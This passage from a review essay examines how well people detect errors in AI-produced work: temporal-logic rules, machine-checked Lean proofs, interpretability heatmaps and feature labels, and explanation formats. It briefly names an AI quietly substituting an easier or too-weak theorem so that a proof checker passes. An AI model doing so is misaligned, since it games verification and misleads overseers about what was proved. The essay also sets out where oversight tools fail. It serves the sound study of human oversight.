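One group just read the rules. The other two had to draw paths that followed each rule, either three winning paths before approving it or one losing path before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, software checked that the paths followed the rule.

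| | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the margin of error on the 5-point gain is about 11 points. Drawing paths could still improve accuracy a fair amount, but it takes about twice as long.

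Without the software check, 34 percent of the paths people drew broke the rule. Correct paths could also mislead people. When a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that followed the rule. Three winning paths show that a win is possible, but people had to judge whether the rule guaranteed one. One participant took a more useful approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

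### Operators that look like English

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding what a single operator means. The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk by a roboticist whose introduction to temporal logic contained an error. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

The participants were students from a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. They translated short formulas in linear temporal logic, which has similar operators but no time windows, into English, and English sentences into formulas.

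| | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

The word "until" caused much of the trouble. In ordinary English, the rule "the door is locked until an employee arrives" holds on a day when nobody comes and the door stays locked, but in linear temporal logic it fails on that day because "until" requires the second event to happen eventually. Half of the first group of students missed this, as did two of the researchers. Some people also thought the door had to unlock when the employee arrived, which the formula does not require.

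Another common error was to overlook a missing "always". Without that word, the rule "if the alarm rings, the door is locked" applies only to the first moment, so an alarm that starts ringing five steps later while the door is open does not break it. Many readers thought the rule applied at every moment.

People did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which is encouraging if an AI writes the formula and a person only has to check it. But if the AI leaves out an "always" and the person reads it in, the person's translation will match the original request, which can lead them to approve a faulty rule.

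Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and saw signs of the same bias as in their own experiment, with people finding it harder to recognise sequences that broke the formula. But scores were higher overall, perhaps because checking one sequence is easier than considering every possible one.

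### Proofs as trees and as text

People may also need to follow a valid proof to find errors in the statements it starts from. Software that reasons from an ontology, a set of formal statements about a field such as medicine, sometimes reaches odd conclusions, for example that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. A proof shows which statements led to the conclusion, so that someone can correct any that are wrong.

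*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies of such proofs, three of which compared trees with text. The largest of these gave 173 people four proofs each, one as a static tree, one as an interactive tree, one as static text and one as interactive text. The proofs used nonsense words so that nobody could rely on what they already knew, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." Such sentences are easy to misread because "only" does not imply "some". For example, "Anna has only cats as pets" can be true even if Anna has no pets.

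For some questions, participants had to identify which statement could replace a step in the proof. For others, they had to identify which parts of a summary of the proof were wrong, which is close to error detection, but the paper reports one score for both kinds. The average score was 2.36 out of 12. Neither trees nor interactivity made a detectable difference, though people ranked trees as easier to understand than text. With scores this low, the study was unlikely to detect a benefit even if a format helped. Everyone received the same payment regardless of performance, and Alrabbaa and colleagues suspect that some participants rushed.

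The last study used simpler proofs and letters instead of nonsense words, and its 108 participants averaged 2.30 out of 6. Alrabbaa and colleagues count it as further evidence that neither trees nor text works better. But they stopped their analysis when a reasoning test did not predict participants' scores, and they report no direct comparison of the two formats from this study.

### Teaching the logic, or avoiding it

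One response is to teach more people to read temporal logic. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which the player is a magician whose spells work only when a formula is true. Each turn, the player can switch up to two of four runes on or off, and the history of these settings determines which formulas are true. Enemies' special attacks also depend on formulas, so the player has reason to make those formulas false.

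The paper explains the game's design and does not measure what players learn. The cards leave out "until", one of the operators that Greenman and colleagues' participants most often misread, although the underlying software supports it. Players also practice with one history at a time, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to think about every history a rule allows.

Software can help by generating examples of the behaviour a formula permits. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers used such a tool while turning a road-safety standard into formulas. Even though they had backgrounds in logic, they found it useful for noticing where a formula differed from what they had meant.

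The system in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does not require the person to read formulas. It keeps a list of candidate rules and looks for a sequence of events that one rule allows and another forbids. The person says whether that sequence is acceptable, and the system discards every rule that classifies it differently.

Their example is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. One candidate requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. Another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The system distinguishes them with the second of these sequences:

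| Sequence | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pick up, pick up, deliver | Allowed | Forbidden |

The user rejects the second sequence, which rules out the first candidate. The system can also ask plain questions, such as whether something required is missing. In this example, it found the intended rule after 16 labelled sequences with the user's answer to such a question, and after 20 without it.

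Applied to the capture-the-flag rule, this method could show people the robot waiting at the flag until time runs out and let them judge whether that is acceptable. Anyone who knows the game would reject it. Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of such a case themselves, which seems to be the hard part.

Roy and Huang tested their system on 36 target rules. When sequences could contain events in any order, it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the first ten. However, a program stood in for the user and labelled every sequence correctly. A real person will sometimes mislabel a sequence, and a single wrong label removes the correct rule from the list.

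### What a proof checker takes over

Mathematics has a similar problem on a larger scale, because AI systems now write proofs that few people can check line by line. Mistakes in proofs written as ordinary text can get past several reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held. Three reviews of another AI-assisted manuscript by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

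A proof checker removes the need to look for wrong steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In practice this requires software, and the most popular among mathematicians is Lean. A Lean proof is a kind of program, and Lean's core, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. If a step used the adult ticket price where an earlier step had established the child's price, the kernel would reject the proof.

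Formal proofs can be far too long to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of combined work to write. In 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof line by line to know that it is valid. But according to the manual for the proof assistant Lean, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement means what it was intended to mean. The overseer still has to read that statement and any definitions it relies on.

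### False statements and weak ones

Consider the claim that subtracting 1 from a number makes it smaller:

```
theorem one_less (n : Nat) : n - 1 < n
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are no negative ones, so Lean defines any subtraction that would go below zero to give 0. The theorem looks right, but it is false when n is 0, because n − 1 is then also 0, and 0 is not less than 0.

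People usually notice this kind of mistake, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. The author can then require n to be greater than 0 or switch to the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a more famous example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. If the theorem is written in Lean for all natural numbers, it is false, because a, b and c can all be 0. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

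A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Suppose a bank wants to prove that customers can't overdraw their accounts:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The whole proof is the part after `:=`. It uses the fact that no natural number is below 0. The theorem holds even for a customer who has 10 euros and withdraws 25, because Lean calculates 10 − 25 as 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the bank's system prevents overdrafts. The bank needed to prove that the system never approves a withdrawal larger than the balance.

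The same quirk can weaken a statement about serious mathematics. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) used the quirk to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, and its proof passed six separate kernel checks.

A successful proof therefore helps rule out a statement that is accidentally false, but not one that is accidentally too easy. This matters when the definitions are too long for people to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. Its statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most unusual groups.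 According to Xena, the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

That is reasonable evidence that the definition doesn't leave a group out, because an omission would make the list incomplete and the theorem false. It would not help detect a definition that includes groups that don't belong on the list, because a broader definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

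Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

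Some checks in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* are more mechanical: whether the code compiles, whether the compiled code includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. An extra axiom could assume what needed to be proved. Even compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

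The kernel is also software, and it has had a soundness bug, a type of bug that can allow a false statement to be proved. For high-risk cases, Lean's manual recommends a tool called the comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using additional proof checkers if desired. This prevents an AI from quietly substituting an easier theorem, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the trusted file.

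### How experts examined the Yang–Mills proof

The checking of a major OpenAI proof in autumn 2026 is an example of this work when the statement itself is difficult. The proof established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. It had a Lean version and a 1,147-page informal version, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

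A committee of five physicists began with the Lean version of the proof. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They were not checking whether the individual steps were valid, because the computer had already done that.

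On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but something other than Yang–Mills theory might have satisfied the statement. The overdraft theorem had the same kind of fault, though this one was far harder to see. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

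To find this weakness, the experts had to ask what else could satisfy the statement. Siu and colleagues' participants seem to have skipped that question when they approved rules that allowed the robot to lose. A single success doesn't show how often experts would catch such a fault, and these specialists knew in advance to examine the statement.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, which no proof checker tests for. Other researchers had criticised the committee for withholding the proof during its review. The committee replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit were good reasons for a short delay, so that experts could publish a proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. But it left the wider physics community to decide on that policy, and released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day,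 marked as unassessed.

Few AI proofs get this much attention. According to Xena, as of mid-November nobody had systematically checked many of the results OpenAI released in October to see whether the formal statements matched the papers.

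## Heatmaps, feature labels and other accounts of a model's internals

No tool can check an account of why a model gave its answer the way a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, produce such accounts in several formats. They have tested heatmaps on people fairly often, mostly with image models. They have tested the newer formats for language models far less, and in most of those tests they didn't ask participants to find a fault.

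### What the outputs show

A heatmap colours the parts of an input that most influenced a model's prediction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to the engineer, the model relies on a tag the hospital adds to its images, so a correct heatmap would colour the tag.

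A feature label describes in words what a unit inside a model responds to. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Another AI then reads passages that activate a feature and writes its label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests the label "mathematics".

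An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". A simplified graph might look like this:

```
Dallas --> Texas --\
                    +--> Austin
capital -----------/
```

If the arrow ran straight from Dallas to Austin, the model might only have associated two Texan cities and could fail on a similar question. But the boxes have feature labels, so a reader can also be misled if "Texas" poorly describes the feature in that box.

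An overseer therefore has to watch for faults in both the model and the account of it. If the heatmap of the knee X-ray marks the tag, the model may rely on the tag, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. If the heatmap marks the knee joint, the model may be sound, or it may rely on the tag without the heatmap showing it.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations for chest X-rays. The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

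Participants saw 20 X-rays with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were working with four different AIs, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers selected the cases so that 70 percent of the suggestions were right.

Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. That is a different property from faithfulness, because a text can describe a real shadow on the lung that had no influence on the model. An explanation can also be correct when the advice is wrong, for example if the shadow is there but isn't pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations:

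| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the formats. But when the advice was wrong, people with only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only the heatmap. They also agreed with the AI more often, in 67.3 percent of all cases against an average of 63.8 percent for the other formats. Because most of the advice was right, a gain of about 3 points on right advice is enough to cancel a loss of 7 points on wrong advice. Text seems mainly to have made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

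The paper describes this as overreliance caused by text. For wrong advice as a whole, it reports that people did worse with text than with the two formats that included a heatmap, but not that they did worse than people with no explanation. The misleading cases give more direct evidence of harm, since people with text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than people with no explanation. In the confusing cases, the same readiness to agree helped. People with text were 6.6 points more accurate than people with the heatmap, because a poor text was less likely to put them off right advice.

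When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases, people were most accurate with text and a heatmap together. They were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. The paper gives the advantage of the combination over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. In the misleading and confusing cases, a heatmap alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

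An overseer can't know in advance which kind of case they have. The experiment doesn't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose cases to spread the radiologists' ratings as evenly as possible. The benefit of both formats in the matching cases remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but some of the other differences did not.

The result may be partly due to the system choosing a diagnosis first and then writing a text based on it, so the text would tend to support the diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong. A heatmap can highlight an irrelevant part of the image, which a doctor may notice. When participants correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, but they did not do this for text explanations.

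Participants nevertheless ranked text explanations first on average and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Heatmaps that are wrong about the model

The radiologists compared explanations with medical facts, not with what the model had done. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of heatmaps that misrepresent the model's decision in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve varied at random, but the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) somewhere in it. Other bumps were about as large, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look.

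For one group, the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions correct | People who could name the rule |
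|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A heatmap could be almost useless even when it covered most of the right stretch. At 70 percent overlap, people predicted clearly worse than with a perfect heatmap, and reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference. The results were inconclusive on whether 85 percent overlap was worse than 100.

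Of the 51 people who had perfect heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's decisions correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, so some people had learned to use the heatmaps without being able to describe what the AI was doing.

People with bad heatmaps also had little sense that anything was wrong. With perfect heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70 percent overlap, 40 percent still agreed, and with 55 percent overlap, 37 percent did, although people with these heatmaps did barely better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the heatmaps were perfect.

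Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so the shifted heatmaps may have misled people or merely failed to help them. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment did not measure whether people could catch one. It measured whether they understood the AI. Overseers need that understanding to anticipate an AI's errors.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find a fault they don't know to look for. They trained image models to rely on an irrelevant text tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

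The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible irrelevant cues. Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, a score for how much the predictions depended on named concepts such as stripes, or a selection of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
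|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked without a warning. The medians are slightly more encouraging, since people without a warning who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. But they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which means they were undecided and had not caught the fault. Training images lowered the ratings of both sound and faulty models, which looks like general doubt rather than detection of the fault.

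The heatmaps themselves explain some of the difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues calculated how closely each one resembled an ideal map that marked only the cue, where 1 means identical. On dog photographs with a tag, the type of heatmap that participants saw averaged 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that didn't. Seeing the tag highlighted was therefore very weak evidence that a model relied on it. An engineer who inspected only photographs without a tag would have little chance of discovering the problem, because the heatmaps would have no tag to mark.

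*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. However, it used an automated measure and did not test whether people notice what the measure detects.

### A neuron that seemed to respond to songs

Feature labels have a similar weakness, because a label can fit every example someone checks and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a clear case in neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They searched several collections of text for the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly.

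| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object, such as a business card |

Anyone who saw only the Quora questions would reasonably label the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs", and an overseer who checked the label against the same questions would find no error. But the label doesn't fit one of the Wikipedia sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, which begins "On 16 June 2006" and reports talks about a football stadium.

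The researchers then tested how easily people see meaningless patterns. They examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, 82 percent of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in the model's activity, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but the annotators showed no sign of being able to tell a real neuron from an arbitrary direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore recommends testing a description on other collections of text.

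Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get units with simpler meanings than BERT's neurons, but the labels given to these units can also be wrong. One feature in DECODE responds to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The obvious label is "words beginning with sta", but the feature appears to skip "state", which has its own feature. A list of examples that activate the first feature can't reveal this exception, because "state" isn't on it. An expert noticed it only when comparing the two features.

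Trying new inputs can expose the same kind of error. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring features, a user investigating superheroes tests a related feature and finds that it responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules.

### Experts checking thousands of labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues built DECODE to help people check labels on a larger scale. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features of the language model Gemma 2. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and software extended those judgements to the remaining features. In the usual automated approach, AI models score each label on how well it predicts when its feature is active.

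Some features respond to no consistent pattern, so any label for them is misleading. The automated scoring identified only 10 percent of these features and rated 58 percent as well explained. The experts identified between 67 and 87 percent of them across their sessions, but recognised only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained features, compared with 84 percent for the automated scoring.

These percentages rest on 233 features that one of the paper's authors classified with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so they measure agreement with one person's careful judgment. Many of those features were also deliberately difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had inspected, but only 0.23 to 0.29 on those the software had classified for them. Being able to spot a bad label may therefore help little if nobody has time to look at most of the labels.

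One expert read the AI-written descriptions before the example passages. The description of one feature was the word "missing", and the expert rejected it because few passages seemed to match. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This happened with three features, but not to the two experts who looked at the passages first.

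The wording of a label also affects how easily someone can test it. "References to color" could describe a feature that responds only to the word "color", one that also responds to "coloring", or one that responds to "red" and "blue". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced such labels with a notation that separates these meanings:

```
[:symbol color:]    color
[:lexeme color:]    color, colors, coloring
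[:field color:]     red, blue
```

In automated tests, the notation was about as accurate as ordinary language. It was also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard kinds of label. Boggust and colleagues report that it helped people understand accurately what features do. That should make it easier to notice when a feature doesn't match its label, but the two tasks are separate.

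### Tests of people and tests of AI

The closest test of fault-finding with these newer tools is *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight machine-learning practitioners two known faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, words written on an object overrode what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one, such as from doctor to nurse.

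The eight participants first saw which internal components had contributed most to a prediction, with labels and example images. They could then turn components up or down and run the model again. Seven identified the model's problem with written words, and all eight identified its gender bias. All eight corrected both problems, including some who had not worked out what the fault was or which component caused it.

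These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the tool helped, because nobody attempted the tasks without it. Participants also saw the true label beside each image and knew they were debugging, so they had to explain an error they could already see, which is easier than finding one.

There is little evidence from people working with language models, and no controlled study appears to have compared how well they find planted faults with and without feature labels or attribution graphs. Most studies with people measure something else. ConceptViz's 12 participants, all computer science students, evaluated how well the tool helped them explore features. *PatchLens* (2026) showed that people with no formal background in AI could run two interpretability techniques on a model with 70 billion parameters. It studied how they learned and how demanding they found the tool.

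In other studies, AI models do the work and people only check it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had AI agents explain parts of a model, and human annotators and AI judges graded the explanations. *RouterInterp* (2026) asked two people and an AI to decide whether labels applied to 150 short texts. The AI agreed with the people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. This supports using AI to apply labels, but it isn't evidence that a person reading the labels would find a fault in the model.

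AI is also starting to label the features in attribution graphs, because labelling them by hand takes a lot of work, as *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) points out. An overseer may then receive a graph in which AI wrote every label and no person checked any.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends an experiment that would address the gap. Researchers would show people a model's errors and measure how accurately and quickly they identify the cause, with and without an explanation. According to the review, such experiments are difficult because they are expensive and because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor, and vice versa.

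## Why the experiments point in different directions

Plain written steps came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and first in Lim and colleagues'. Translating logical formulas into English made no difference, while splitting database queries into blocks more than doubled the share of errors that students caught. These experiments differed in much more than format:

| Experiment | Formats compared | Readers | Share faulty | Errors | Main measure and result |
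|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Plain text, interactive text, code, graph | 125 undergraduates | 90% | Injected | Faulty step named: graph 85%, plain text 66% |
| Lim and colleagues | Six written layouts | 50 people from university classes | 43% | Injected | Faulty step named: plain steps 88%, plan 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Query whole or in blocks | 20 students | 65% | Natural | Faulty queries caught: blocks 10 of 11, whole 4 of 11 |
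| Nguyen and colleagues | Text with or without highlights | 63 students | 50% | Natural | Wrong answers caught: highlights 55%, plain 72% |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Answer, summary, full trace | 559 people | 50% | Natural | Problems solved out of 10: answer 6.2, summary 6.1, trace 5.5 |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Answer, summary, trace, one-sided, two-sided | 125 high-school graduates | 50% | Natural | Answers judged correctly: 53% to 61%, no clear ranking |
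| Si and colleagues | One-sided, two-sided, Wikipedia passages | 80 people | 22% | Natural | Correct when the AI was wrong: one-sided 35%, two-sided 56% |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | 21 judges | 50% | Assigned to the AI | Right answer chosen: debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | Table of running values, plain list | 28 participants | Most | Natural | Right bug fix found: table 28 of 28, list 20 of 28 |
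| Siu and colleagues | Formula, English, tree | 62 people | 50% | Designed | Rules judged correctly: 45%, no clear difference |
| Kayser and colleagues | Heatmap, text, both, neither | 85 medical students and doctors | 30% | Natural | When the AI was wrong: text 6 points less accurate than heatmap |

### How cheaply a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person check whether the AI's answer is right. For a person and an AI to make better decisions together than either would alone, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Someone who can't check an answer can only follow the AI blindly, and do no better than the AI alone, or ignore it, and do no better than they would without it. The explanation therefore has to make checking an answer easier than working it out.

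Some explanations make an AI's answer easier to check. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall much faster than they could search the maze. But Fok and Weld argue that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the text that influenced it most. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read to the end of the review to learn that the reviewer calls the film terrible.

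Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed checking in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public. They counted written rationales as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic problems, and someone sorting them in advance might have done it differently. The standard is also strict, because a format can help an overseer catch more errors and still not meet it if the AI alone would have been more accurate.

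The maze example comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which directly varied the effort needed to check the AI's answer. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the path it suggested went through a wall.

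Some people saw only the suggestion, some saw the path highlighted on the maze, and others saw the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). The highlighted and written paths contain the same information, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of format in the literature. The published estimates appear to be in log-odds, which convert to these ratios:

| Comparison | Maze size | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
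|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 1.2 times as high | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 2.5 times as high | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 5.7 times as high | 2.4 to 16 |
| Path in words, against highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 5.1 times as high | 1.7 to 16 |
| Path in words, against highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 5.1 times as high | 2.0 to 13 |

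By these figures, a typical person who accepted half the wrong answers when the path was written in words would accept about 16 percent of them when it was highlighted. The written path was not detectably better than no path. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that explanations make no difference in easy mazes, but the interval in the first row is too wide to establish that.

In the largest mazes, people with the highlighted path were also more accurate overall. The AI was usually right, so a general reluctance to accept its answers would have lowered their accuracy. The path must therefore have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Lower pay also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, with odds about 2.5 times as high when a correct maze earned 1 cent instead of 50.

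In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it rejected every wrong answer. But the software could colour the path only because it already had the location of the mistake, so this version was closer to an error detector than to a new format.

Mazes also make errors unusually easy to recognise, because every wrong path visibly crosses a wall. A paragraph of reasoning can be wrong without breaking any rule a reader can see. Vasconcelos and colleagues earlier tried a similar experiment with highlighted answers in Wikipedia passages, but they saw no large effect and stopped it early.

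The theory that formats help by making checking easier can explain Siu and colleagues' result, because none of their formats helped with the hard part, which was imagining a plan that followed the rule and still lost. It less easily explains why people missed more wrong answers with Nguyen and colleagues' highlights, which made it easier to trace a number to its source. Perhaps the colours made the wrong thing easy to check. But if every failure can be explained that way afterwards, the theory is not much use for predicting which formats will help.

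### Whether the task is verbal or visual

The best format may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Another 80 answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and 20 people received each kind of help.

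On the LSAT questions, people did best with explanations that ChatGPT-5 had written:

| What came with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

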